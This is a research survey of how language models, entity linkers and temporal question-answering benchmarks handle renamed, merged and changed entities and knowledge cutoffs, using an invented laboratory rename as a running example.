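*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) comes closest to a measurement. It reports how ChatGPT judged 20 true headlines and 20 false ones. ChatGPT called 18 of the false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed three of the true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13, in some cases because it had no information on whether the event had happened. The four it called false are denials in the sense used here only if the model had no information about the events, and the scores don't show whether that was the case.

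Results from other fact-checking tests conflict. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models performed much worse on claims from after their cutoffs, but overall performance covers both true and false claims, so the drop could come from accepting false ones. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT was more lenient than journalists about political statements made after its cutoff. The journalists had rated 72% of those statements as false or worse, a larger share than for earlier statements, so leniency was an easy error to make. Missing knowledge seems able to make a model either believe or disbelieve a claim, but the models in these studies are old.

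General knowledge sometimes lets a model reject a claim about an event it has not learned about. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes how researchers chose such events for a model. They asked it about 20 events, found that it had already learned about 12, and kept the other eight. In the final set of 240 false claims about those eight, the model reported that general knowledge was enough to refute 122 and that it had no reliable basis for judging 108. General knowledge can refute a claim that a conference implanted microchips in people. It is almost no help against a claim that a laboratory changed its name, because organisations often do that.

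The documented incidents involve dates more than names. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy posted that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept suggesting that he was trying to trick it. Two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024, and it replied that the date was in the future. Willison's case is more surprising because the events fell six months before the model's documented cutoff of June 2025, so it may well have had information about them. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite both posts, but neither post shows how often this happens.

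A date in the prompt should prevent the simplest of these errors, since it reliably changes the year that many models state. But a model can't determine from the date whether a reported rename is true.

### Training on text marked with its date

Another approach is to give the model dates during training. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues argued in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) that ordinary training mixes facts from different years. A model trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" has no date to separate them, and may end up with low confidence in both. Only about 4% of sentences in their collection of news articles mentioned a year from the period the collection covered.

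"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" proposes a remedy, which is to put the year of publication in front of each piece of text, as in "year: 2014". The paper compares two versions of T5, an early Google model, trained on the same news from 2010 to 2018, one with these labels and one without. It tests them on TempLAMA, a new set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries built from Wikidata, in which the right answer depends on the year. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for __" should give Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. TempLAMA covers nine relations, including employer, owner, head coach and head of government, but none of them concerns an entity's name.

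The labelled model scored 29.6 on queries about 2010 to 2018, against 28.1 for the unlabelled one, on a scale where 100 means that every word matches. The gain is small, but some of the differences between their answers are clear cases of misdating. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, the unlabelled model answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the labelled model correctly answered David Cameron. The labels also made the model easier to update. When the researchers added news from 2019, the labelled model needed 10,000 further training steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000, and it forgot little of the older material.

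For 2019 and 2020, which lay beyond the training data, the labelled model scored 22.2 against 19.8 for the other model. Neither could predict facts that had changed. The labelled model scored higher because it was better at repeating facts that still held. Its confidence also fell faster for facts that had changed before. That faster drop is useful for deciding when to hedge, although part of the evidence comes from only 86 handwritten queries.

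A publication date is only a rough guide to when a fact held. An article from 2018 may discuss 1998, and a page may use an organisation's new name for everything it did under the old one. If the method of using publication dates carries over to renames, it should work best on news, which mostly uses the name current at the time.

Researchers have since tried to adjust models after the main training. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Bowen Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2, which has a 2022 cutoff, mostly answered questions as if the year were about 2019, and that fine-tuning could move its answers towards 2022. In *Time Is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Kai Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned models on text from single periods, then combined the parameter changes to suit periods in between. However, in the experiments on the current year, fine-tuning that corrected the stated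 year left the tenses mostly unchanged.

### Answering as of a past date

Historians, and investors who test a strategy on old data, may want a model to answer as of 2015 without using anything that came later. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the use of later facts *leakage*. Their paper, *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, opens with the example of a model that has to describe Twitter as of 1 May 2015 and should not mention Elon Musk's purchase or the later name X.

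Researchers set cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before an event and counted an answer as leakage if it gave the true outcome. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both instructions worked better before the question than after it. But strong models still leaked.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
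| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after critique training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

This measure counts a correct forecast as a leak. Many outcomes are easy to guess the day before, which may explain part of the steep drop for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's rate hardly changes with the gap, which is harder to explain by good guesses.

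The last row shows the results of the paper's own method. GPT-5.4 examined candidate answers, explained which facts in them became known only after the cutoff, and gave a verdict. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to produce these critiques. Although Qwen2.5 was not trained on the answers themselves, it leaked far less when it answered questions directly. The gain was smaller on longer, Wikipedia-style texts, where the share of claims from after the cutoff fell from 21.8% to 14.0% and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. When the critiques checked only whether facts were true, not when they became known, leakage on these texts did not fall (22.0%).

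A simpler method changes only the prompt. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting a model to restate its assigned cutoff in one sentence, then recall a few relevant facts with their years, and only then answer. On questions about changed facts, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 68.1% to 80.3% and GPT-4o's from 64.7% to 74.3%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 80.7% to 78.8%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate, from 50.5% to 25.1%, on questions that required the model to work out what would have followed if later events had not happened, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts that the model was supposed to ignore.

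Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events since the thirteenth century. The model is asked whether an event has ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before it. Their prompts raised Llama's average from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer under these cutoffs is always "No", so a model that always answered "No" would get full marks. A version of the test for renames would need dates before and after the change. As of January 2024, the example model should call the institute Northgate and not mention Halden. As of April 2024, it should accept that the Halden Centre exists.

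## How does entity-linking research deal with names that change?

Entity linking keeps an entity separate from its names. Each entity has an entry in a knowledge base, with an identifier (in Wikidata, a Q followed by a number) that stays the same when the name changes. If the linker, the program that matches names to entries, finds the same identifier for "Northgate Institute" and "Halden Centre", the rename causes no problem. But the linker first has to match the name to the identifier, and the best-known test of how linkers handle change over time leaves out most former names.

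### Four steps, and how a name change breaks each one

Suppose the knowledge base dates from February 2024, just before the rename, and has an entry for the Northgate Institute. The linker has to process articles from the next two years.

The first step is to detect mentions, the stretches of text that name something. "Halden Centre" is easy because of the word "Centre", but "Halden Orme" looks like a person's name, and a detector could label it as one. Holzmann, Tahmasebi and Risse (2017), in *Named Entity Evolution Recognition on the Blogosphere*, describe a cruder mistake by a real program, which extracted "Obama Friday" as a name from "we met Obama Friday".

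Next, the linker makes a short list of candidates, the entries that the mention might refer to. The simplest method is to look up the mention in a table of known names. "Halden Centre" is not in the table, so the Northgate entry is left off the list, and no later step can add it. Newer linkers compare the text around the mention with the description in each entry, so they might list Northgate for an article about salmonella tests at the Halden Centre, even though the name is unfamiliar.

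The linker then ranks the candidates by how well they fit the context. Many linkers also use a *prior*, which is the share of past links with the same wording that led to a given entry:

P(entity | mention) = links with this wording that lead to the entity ÷ all links with this wording

If, hypothetically, 95 of 100 links with the text "Halden" led to the Norwegian town of that name, the town's prior would be 0.95. Priors come from old text, so they favour whatever a name used to mean.

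Language models have a similar bias. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Amazon and Jaguar. The models chose the right meaning 85.4% of the time when it was the one they generally preferred, and 74.5% when it wasn't. With a hint ("company Apple"), the figures rose to 99.0% and 85.1%. The models are old and the study didn't test names reused after a rename, but a reused name such as "Grok Build" could cause the same problem.

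Finally, the linker must be able to return NIL, which means that none of the candidate entries matches. Name changes cause the most difficulty here. Neither "Halden Centre" nor "Halden Orme" is in the knowledge base, but only "Halden Orme" should get NIL, because it names a new entity created by the merger, while "Halden Centre" is a new name for the institute already listed as Northgate. If the linker returns NIL too readily, it will give the institute a second entry (splitting), and if it returns NIL too rarely, it will attach Halden Orme to the Northgate entry (conflation). The names alone don't distinguish a rename from a merger, so the linker needs text that reports which one happened.

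### Finding name changes in news, blogs and Wikipedia

Librarians and historians met this problem before developers of language models did. A reader who searches a newspaper archive for Volgograd will miss the wartime coverage, which calls the city Stalingrad. In 2012 Nina Tahmasebi and colleagues published a method that looks for such changes automatically, using the archive of *The New York Times*. Holzmann and colleagues describe how it works:

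1. Find a burst, a period when the name suddenly appears much more often, and treat the year around it as a likely time of change.
2. Collect the articles from that year and extract all the names in them.
3. Connect names that often appear near each other.
4. Merge names that share words, such as "Cardinal Ratzinger" and "Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger".
5. Filter out the connected names that probably belong to something else, and keep the rest as other names for the same entity.

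The third step lets the method connect "Joseph Ratzinger" with "Pope Benedict", which share no words. With the best filter, more than 90% of the names the method found were right (its precision), and it found more than 80% of the right names (its recall). That filter had to be trained on hand-labelled examples.

Blogs were harder because bloggers often link to rival products, neighbouring countries and previous office-holders, so more unrelated names turn up together. One merging rule joined "Chancellor Angela Merkel" with "Chancellor Gerhard Schroeder" because both begin with the same title. Another created the name "Prime Minister Blair Witch Project". Holzmann and colleagues dropped the first rule and kept names produced by the second only if they had an entry in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They also used DBpedia to compare types, so that the Vatican, a place, would not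 be treated as another name for a pope.

This method would probably miss the Northgate rename, because a regional food laboratory is unlikely to cause a burst in the news. Its definition of a name change is also loose. The expected answers for Barack Obama include "Senator Obama" and "President Obama", which reflect changes of role, and the paper counts the Czech Republic and Slovakia as later names of Czechoslovakia, which split into two countries. That is reasonable for a search engine, whose users want all the relevant documents, but a model that treated all these names as renames would make mistakes.

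In the Wikipedia study described earlier, Holzmann and Risse also looked for passages that state a change outright. For 226 of the 918 dated changes (25%), a single sentence contained the old name, the new name and the year. For 389 (42%), all three appeared within three sentences. Results were similar in a smaller check on products and companies, where 14 of 45 changes (31%) had all three in one sentence and 22 (49%) had them within three.

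These figures may slightly overstate how often Wikipedia explains a rename. The program only checked that the names and the year appeared, so it would also count a sentence about something else that happened that year. Still, many of the passages contain words such as "became" or "rename", which makes them easy to recognise. For the other half or more of the changes, a program would have to piece the rename together from distant parts of the article or find it elsewhere.

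### TempEL

*TempEL* (Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed test of entity linking over time, uses ten yearly snapshots of English Wikipedia, from 1 January 2013 to 1 January 2022. The links in each snapshot are the mentions, and the articles are the entries. Each yearly test has 46,765 mentions of 10,000 continuing entities, which exist in all ten snapshots, and 1,450 mentions of 373 new entities, which first appear in that year's snapshot. These numbers are the same every year, so changes in accuracy can't come from changes in the size of the test.

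The baseline linker is a *bi-encoder*. It turns the text around a mention into a list of numbers, does the same for each entry's title and description, and picks the 64 entries whose numbers are closest to the mention's. A result counts as correct if the right entry is anywhere among the 64, so the test covers only the second of the four steps, producing candidates. The researchers trained a separate version on each year's data and tested every version on every year.

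| Training year | Continuing entities, 2013 test | Continuing entities, 2022 test | New entities, 2013 test | New entities, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 78.5% | 75.0% | 91.0% | 68.8% |
| 2021 | 78.8% | 75.7% | 91.0% | 76.1% |
| 2022 | 79.0% | 76.0% | 90.5% | 73.2% |

Zaporojets and colleagues report that performance falls by up to 3.1 percentage points for continuing entities and up to 17.9 for new ones. In the published results, however, the version trained on 2013 data falls further on new entities, by about 22 points between the 2013 and 2021 tests.

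Outdated training explains less than half of the 3.1-point drop. On the 2022 test, the linker trained on 2022 data beat the one trained on 2013 data by only one point. The 2022 version also did 3 points worse on the 2022 test than on the 2013 one, although its training was up to date. Zaporojets and colleagues suggest that the task becomes harder because Wikipedia keeps growing and the linker has to choose among more entries that resemble one another. They also compared the 2013 and 2022 descriptions of 100 continuing entities and found that the wording had usually changed but the meaning had not.

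Recent training data matters more for new entities, at least when they are really new. About 90% of 100 sampled new entities were either recurring events, such as that year's edition of a tennis tournament, or topics split off from existing articles, and these were fairly easy to link. The 2021 test was much harder because nearly a quarter of its new entities concerned COVID-19. Training on 2021 data instead of 2013 data raised accuracy on that test by about 7 points. Halden Orme resembles the easier cases, since its predecessors already have entries. This might help a linker find related entries, but it also makes the linker more likely to confuse Halden Orme with its predecessors.

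TempEL is a poor test of former names because it filters out many of them. It excludes redirects, such as the one from a renamed article's old title, and the mentions that point to them. These mentions made up between 1.0% and 1.5% of the total, depending on the year. For example, if an older article still links to "Northgate Institute" after the institute's page has moved to "Halden Centre", TempEL drops that link. It would keep a link to the new page that still displays the old name.

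The second filter would then probably remove it. To stop linkers from scoring well by always choosing a name's usual meaning, the researchers dropped mentions with a prior above 0.5. If all 40 links with the text "Northgate Institute" lead to the institute, the prior is 40 ÷ 40 = 1, and all 40 are dropped. "Northgate" alone might stay, because it could also mean a street or a shopping centre. The former names left in TempEL are therefore mostly ambiguous, and the results can't show how well a linker handles a distinctive former name. But the dataset keeps each entity's identifiers and its title in every year, so a researcher could pick out the entities whose titles changed and rebuild the test without these filters.

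### Newer linkers and language models

Later systems use relations between entities as well as their descriptions. *TIGER* (2024) adds these relations, and *CYCLE* (2024) compares them across years to keep similar entities distinct. This could help with renames, because a renamed institute may keep its director and parent ministry. Both papers report improvements over earlier linkers, but they build on TempEL's data and so probably have the same gap in their coverage of former names.

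*DELICATE* (2025), a linker for historical texts, also uses dates. It ranks candidates partly by how close in time the entity is to the text, and by whether the entity is of the expected type. The date comparison should keep it from linking a 2018 article to Halden Orme, which did not exist until 2025. It would not flag an article supposedly from 2018 that mentions the "Halden Centre", because the institute did exist in 2018. Detecting that error would require data on when the name came into use.

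Language models can also link entities, but they have trouble recalling identifiers. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which GPT-3.5 invented Wikidata identifiers so often that its precision was below 1%, though newer models may do better. The researchers switched to Wikipedia page titles, which are easier for a model to produce. But a title changes when editors rename the page. A model that learned the old title will keep giving it, and the answer will lead to the right entry only if the system follows redirects.

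A safer design gives the model a list of candidates and lets it choose. Three prompts from 2026 show how differently researchers set the burden of proof:

- *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) asks whether two records describe the same entity and tells the model to look for conflicts, such as different dates. If it finds none, it should answer "same". GPT-5 Nano scored 94.95% with this prompt on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.
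- *Debate to Align* (2026) lists former names as one kind of evidence, but tells the model to judge from names alone and to abstain if they leave any ambiguity.
- *Follow the Entities* (2026) supplies the whole document and allows three answers: an existing entry, a new one or "unresolved". Its prompt warns that similar names are not proof of identity.

The first prompt would correctly join Northgate and the Halden Centre if their records agreed on the founding date and address. But it also instructs the model not to treat missing information as a sign of difference, so two nearly empty records could be joined by default. The second can use only renames the model learned in training. The third seems best suited to recent changes, because the document may contain the words "formerly the Northgate Institute". None of these prompts has separate results for renamed entities, so this comparison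 is inferred from how they work.

Models also have difficulty recognising when no existing entry matches a mention. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) tested open models on historical documents and found that they sometimes linked such mentions to a Wikidata entry anyway. Adding a separate step that asks whether the answer is "none of these" generally caught more of these cases. But it also raised many false alarms in a set of classical commentaries, where only 2.4% of mentions had no entry and F1 for detecting them was between 0.129 and 0.167. A developer who expects few new entities may therefore do better without the extra step. New entities should be more common in text written after a model's knowledge cutoff, which favours including it.

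### Why similar names do not settle who owns whom

Names are even less useful for working out who owns a company than for identifying it. In *Presenting Terrorizer*, Ascione and Sterzi (2024) found 89 versions of Nokia's name in US patent applications, including misspellings and the names of subsidiaries. Programs that count differing letters would rate two of Nokia's businesses as very different because their full names are long and have little in common, but would rate "IMTECH, INC." and "AMTECH, INC.", two separate companies, as nearly the same. Most of the earlier methods they review leave out subsidiaries and changes of ownership. One Japanese project that traced name changes through company histories had to email some of the companies to ask about them.

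Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured the difficulty with the CORPFAM benchmark, which uses 2025 US federal contract data in which each supplier reports its ultimate parent company. It has 54,864 pairs of company names from 10,307 corporate families, and the task is to say whether the second company owns the first. Gupta divided the pairs by how much the names have in common. "Identical" names match once capitalization and punctuation are standardized. "Visible" pairs share at least one distinctive word, not counting generic words like "Holdings". "Invisible" pairs share none, as with Blue Aerospace LLC and its parent, HEICO Corp.

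| Method | True links found, identical names | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shared distinctive words | 99.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% |
| Similar sequence of letters | 100.0% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Shared three-letter fragments | 100.0% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Similar meaning (a small neural network) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 4.7% |

As Gupta points out, exact match and shared words score zero in the last column because of how "invisible" is defined. The other results in that column are more informative, because those methods could in principle have scored above zero.

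In real use, most invisible pairs would not reach this stage. With over 114,000 companies there are 6.5 billion possible pairs, so a system has to select candidates first. Gupta tried seven ways to select them, including one that ignored names and used addresses. Together they proposed 13 million pairs, which contained only 6.8% of the invisible links. Addresses are little help because 94% of the parent companies never appear as suppliers, so the data has no address for them.

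To test whether links between such different names were errors in the data, Gupta checked 794 of them against the lists of subsidiaries that parent companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and confirmed 64.2%. The same procedure confirmed only 0.16% when it used the lists of other, randomly chosen companies. Most of the links are evidently real, although some errors surely remain.

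Nothing in the names "Blue Aerospace" and "HEICO" reveals the purchase that connects the companies, so the system needs a document that reports it, not a better way of comparing names. The same reasoning should apply to a complete change of name, such as Northgate to Halden, although CORPFAM tests ownership and not renames. Gupta did not test any large language model. A strong one may have learned many of these links, and many renames, during training, but only from text about the companies, because the names don't reveal them.

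### The dated name record

What a linker lacks in all these cases is a statement of which entity had which name, and when. A *dated name record* supplies this. It gives an entity's identifier, a name, the dates the name was valid and the source. For the example, with invented identifiers and sources, the records would be:

| Identifier | Name | Valid from | Valid to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
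| E1 | Northgate Institute | 2015 | March 2024 | Founding charter |
| E1 | Halden Centre | March 2024 | January 2025 | Notice of the new name |
| E2 | Orme Laboratory | Unknown | January 2025 | Merger agreement |
| E3 | Halden Orme | January 2025 | Still valid | Merger agreement |

The first two rows have the same identifier, so everything true of E1's history holds under both names. From these rows a program can tell that a report from 2018 came out under the name Northgate, and a search tool can look for both names. The records don't show how E3 is related to E1 and E2, however. For that, the knowledge base needs typed relations:

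- *Renamed to* connects two names of one entity.
- *Absorbed by* connects an entity to another that took it over.
- *Brand of* connects a trading name or product line to the company behind it.
- *Split from* connects a new entity to the one it came out of.

Of the four relations, only "renamed to" has the same entity on both sides, so after a rename a program may carry over the founding date, past publications and contracts. If a company founded in 1990 absorbs one founded in 2010, neither date changes, and a program that merged the two entries would get one of them wrong. None of the four relations quite fits the merger that created Halden Orme, which needs a fifth, such as "formed by merger of", with two predecessors.

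Beránek separates the first three of these relations but omits "split from", and proposes rules for when a software agent may merge two entries. The agent needs evidence that the two records describe the same legal entity, or that one name replaced the other during the relevant period. Without such evidence, it should leave the question open rather than conclude that the entities are different. An acquisition or a shared brand is not enough. Beránek also points out that identifiers can be reused. In an invented example, a supplier code passes from one company to an unrelated one, so a matching code is evidence only if the dates match too. The rules seem sensible, but Beránek has not tested whether they reduce errors.

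### Where former names are on record

In 2014, Holzmann and Risse found that popular knowledge bases such as DBpedia and Freebase listed some alternative names but not when a name was introduced or whether it was still valid. Several registries now record more, though in different ways.

| Registry | Former names | Links to successors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Yes, with optional start and end dates | Yes, including "replaced by", "merged into" and "separated from" |
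| SEC company files | Yes, with dates | No general field |
| Legal Entity Identifier system, for companies in financial markets | Yes, and dated records of events such as a change of name | Yes |
| Research Organization Registry | Yes, but as undated aliases | Yes, but undated |

The Legal Entity Identifier system comes closest to a full dated name record, but it covers only organisations that have registered for an identifier. Wikidata covers almost any kind of entity, but volunteers have to add the dates, and many entries lack them. The Research Organization Registry would list "Northgate Institute" as another name for the Halden Centre, without showing that it was the earlier one.

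Official records can also be out of date or wrong. Gupta compared two sources of the same US supplier registration data for 248 companies and found substantively different parents listed in 18.5% of cases. Some companies had changed owner between the two versions, some had not updated their registration after a completed purchase, and some entries were mistaken. In one of the sources, 1,065 of 4,424 subsidiaries had more than one parent on record, and one had nine, because old owners stayed on record when new ones were added. These figures concern owners, and names may be more reliable because a company has good reason to keep its own name correct, but they still show why each record needs dates and a source.

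Products are the largest gap, because the three specialised registries cover organisations and so have no entries for Cursor or Grok Build as products. Unless a Wikidata volunteer has recorded the change, a dated record of the editor's names would have to start from the company's own announcement.

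## What do temporal question-answering benchmarks show about changed entities?

Temporal question-answering benchmarks use records much like the dated name record, but they usually date something other than the name, such as who runs the organisation. Most of their results therefore concern changes of chief executive, prime minister or football club. One exception, from November 2026, tests models on mergers, divisions and new names in Vietnam's local government.

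### Facts with dates attached

A typical benchmark fact has a subject, a relation and a list of values, each with the interval in which it held. The correct answer is the value for the date of the question:

answer(subject, relation, t) = the value whose interval contains t

Suppose Paul Venn directed the Northgate Institute from 2015 to November 2023, and Ruth Adeyemi then took over (both are invented). With E1 as the institute's identifier:

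- answer(E1, director, June 2020) = Paul Venn
- answer(E1, director, April 2024) = Ruth Adeyemi
- answer(E1, director, December 2026) does not exist, because E1 ended with the merger in January 2025.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a fact "drifted" for a given model if its value at the model's cutoff differs from its value now. The paper also separates two kinds of wrong answer. When asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, Llama 2 gave a stale answer, Thomas Tuchel, who is a former coach. For a smaller club, NK Lokomotiva, its answer was someone who does not appear in the club's coaching record, which the paper calls confabulation.

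This design could easily cover renames. If the relation is "official name", the answer for E1 is "Northgate Institute" in February 2024 and "Halden Centre" in April 2024. A merger is harder to represent because it ends two subjects and creates a third. Most benchmarks cover neither renames nor mergers. TempLAMA has no relation for names, and neither do the next two benchmarks to be built on Wikidata.

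### Who held the post, and when

*FreshLLMs* (Tu Vu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early attempt to keep a question-answering benchmark current. People wrote its 600 questions and regularly update the answers. Models without search did poorly on facts that change quickly.

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) checks answers against Wikidata at the time of the test, so the reference answers update automatically. Its 130 facts cover heads of state and government, athletes' teams and the leadership of large organisations. An answer is correct if it matches the current value, outdated if it matches an earlier one, and otherwise irrelevant. GPT-4 scored 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant. This scoring is generous because each question was asked in three wordings and only one answer had to be correct. Averaged over the wordings, GPT-4 was correct 77% of the time.

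*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extended DyKnow to 132 subjects and 1,640 questions, with facts up to the end of 2024. The questions cover a country's president, a company's chief executive, the chairperson or president of an international body or university, and an athlete's club. The researchers tested 15 models on ten tasks, five of which are shown here. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

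| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the holder on a given date | 72.0 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 32.9 |
| Name a past holder, given a passage about the current one | 57.3 | 61.2 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Name the current holder, given a passage about a past one | 61.8 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 24.0 |
| Answer "Unknown" for a date before the first holder | 98.2 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 95.9 |
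| Answer "Unknown" for a date in 2050 | 99.4 | 78.7 | 96.3 | 98.2 |

A passage from the wrong period lowered the score of every model in the table, and Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B mostly failed when they had to ignore newer information. GPT-4o's published average of 79.4 seems to leave out the hardest task, date calculation, where it scored 44.7. Averaging all ten published scores gives 75.9.

Scores also varied widely by type of subject, with models averaging about 80 on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on organisations. A research institute like Northgate most resembles the last group, so a model may well do poorly on questions about it even if its name has never changed.

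The researchers had to decide when each entity began so that they could write questions whose correct answer is "Unknown". For companies and organisations, they used dates before the founding. For Germany, they noted that several states preceded the present Federal Republic, and chose the day before Germany became a nation. Renamed and merged organisations need the same kind of decision. If the question is who directed Halden Orme in 2020, "Unknown" is right because nobody did. But Paul Venn directed the Halden Centre in 2020, under its earlier name. If a researcher took March 2024 as the centre's founding date, the test would mark "Paul Venn" wrong and accept "Unknown" instead.

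The questions about 2050 have a different flaw. The prompt tells the model to answer "Unknown" only if no answer exists, but there may well be a US president in 2050, so a model that follows the instruction literally could lose marks.

### Facts that changed in the past fortnight

*DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) generates questions from changes in Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside an article. Its program compares old and new versions twice a month. For example, the French prime minister changed from Gabriel Attal to Michel Barnier in early September 2024. Four periods between mid-August and mid-October 2024 produced 22,586 questions, 12,443 of them about replaced values and the rest about newly added ones.

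Without any documents, GPT-4o gave an exact match for 8.9% to 11.4% of the questions, depending on the period, and Llama 3.1 8B for 4.0% to 4.8%. With the full text of five retrieved web pages, Llama reached 47.5% to 52.4%. Lin and colleagues then trained Llama on passages with altered facts, rewarding it for using a passage that contained the answer and penalising it for copying from one that did not. This raised its score to between 51.4% and 56.2%.

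GPT-4o scored low mainly because of its early training cutoff. The stated cutoff is October 2023, so its training data could not include the appointment of a prime minister in September 2024. Some of its correct answers are probably about old facts that editors had only recently added to the infobox.

DynaQuest also deliberately removes many name changes. An infobox can change without any change in the world, so Lin and colleagues used a larger Llama model to discard edits between "equivalent entity names", such as "United States" to "U.S." This is sensible in a test of new facts, but it would probably discard renames too. If "Northgate Institute" were renamed "Halden Centre", the filter should discard the edit to a scientist's employer, because the scientist had not changed jobs.

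### How soon will the answer change?

In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) test whether a model can tell that an answer is likely to go out of date. For each question in their dataset, RecencyQA, the model predicts how soon the answer will change rather than giving the answer. It chooses from 12 classes that range from "an hour" through "a few weeks" and "a year" to "never".

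The 4,031 questions also differ in whether this rate is stable. It stays the same for 2,910 *stationary* questions, such as the date of an annual summit, and depends on circumstances for the other 1,121, which are *non-stationary*. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but not between them. An organisation's name would usually be non-stationary, because it may last for decades and then be replaced within months of a merger announcement.

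Of the six open models tested, these two did best when the prompt included examples. The context is a short description of the situation, such as whether the Games are on.

| Model | Stationary | Stationary, with context | Non-stationary | Non-stationary, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 56.4% | 41.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.2% | 61.9% | 34.5% | 41.8% |

Gemma chose the exact class for 52% of all questions and was within one class for 79%. The paper states that questions become harder as their answers change more often, but it gives no separate scores for the 12 classes.

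Piryani and colleagues also gave Gemma the same question in two situations that called for different classes. It was right 46.7% of the time in one and 45.1% in the other, but right in both only 14.8% of the time, compared with about 21% if the two results were independent. This suggests that the model often keeps the same answer when the situation changes. Such a model might still treat Northgate's name as permanent after reading that a merger was planned.

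The labels are imperfect, however. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and any variation made the label non-stationary, even if a majority of three other models had judged the question stationary. Some questions may therefore be labeled non-stationary only because they were difficult for Llama, and those questions would also be harder for other models. Human annotators agreed with the recency label 76% of the time on a sample of 240 questions.

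### When the entities themselves change

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, built a benchmark of 7,995 questions from the official table of old and new units. They call all the local units wards, and classify each pairing of an old ward with a new one:

| Type of change | Pairs |
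|---|---|
| Merged | 9,462 |
| Divided | 972 |
| Unchanged | 127 |
| Renamed only | 5 |

So even here, plain renames are almost absent. The results cover names that changed because of a merger, which is closer to the case of Halden Orme than to that of the Halden Centre.

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, including several of the strongest from 2026. They asked which province an old address belongs to, in three forms: with no date, with "as of" and a recent date, and with a mention of the 2025 reform. At least 20 models knew about the reform, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of the addresses when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of addresses. Adding only the date raised that share to as much as 100%.

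Models that didn't know about the reform rarely named the new province under any wording, so mentioning the reform probably didn't give the answer away. A fairer objection is that an undated question with an old address might be about the provinces as they were before the reform, and some of the questions included the old province's name. A follow-up test used 80 addresses without that name and included the current date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

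This seems to conflict with evolveQA, where a date generally made no difference. Phan and Nguyen point out that the date in evolveQA came before the model's own cutoff. The date they used came after the reform, which is a much better reason to give the new answer. The weak effect of the system prompt also fits the earlier finding that models can state the date they are given without applying it elsewhere.

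The models knew the main changes in the reform but often not the details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. But they gave a ward's new name only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively, even when the question mentioned the reform. Similarly, a model could know that a ministry had reorganised its laboratories without knowing what became of Northgate.

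Phan and Nguyen's main measure counts a response as correct only if it names the new province alone, so it also penalises what may be the most helpful answer, "formerly Bình Dương, now Ho Chi Minh City". They therefore also report how often models give only the old name, which is a better measure of stale answers.

### How much of the evidence concerns names?

| Benchmark | Source | Date of the question | Scoring | What changes | Does the subject's name vary? |
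|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Questions written by people | The present | Current answer | Mixed facts | Not systematically |
| DyKnow (2024) | Wikidata | The present | Correct, outdated or irrelevant | Leaders, teams | No |
| EvolveBench | Wikidata, with manual updates | Stated in most prompts | Exact match | Leaders, clubs | No |
| DynaQuest | Wikipedia infoboxes | A recent half-month | Exact match and partial overlap | Many kinds of fact | No |
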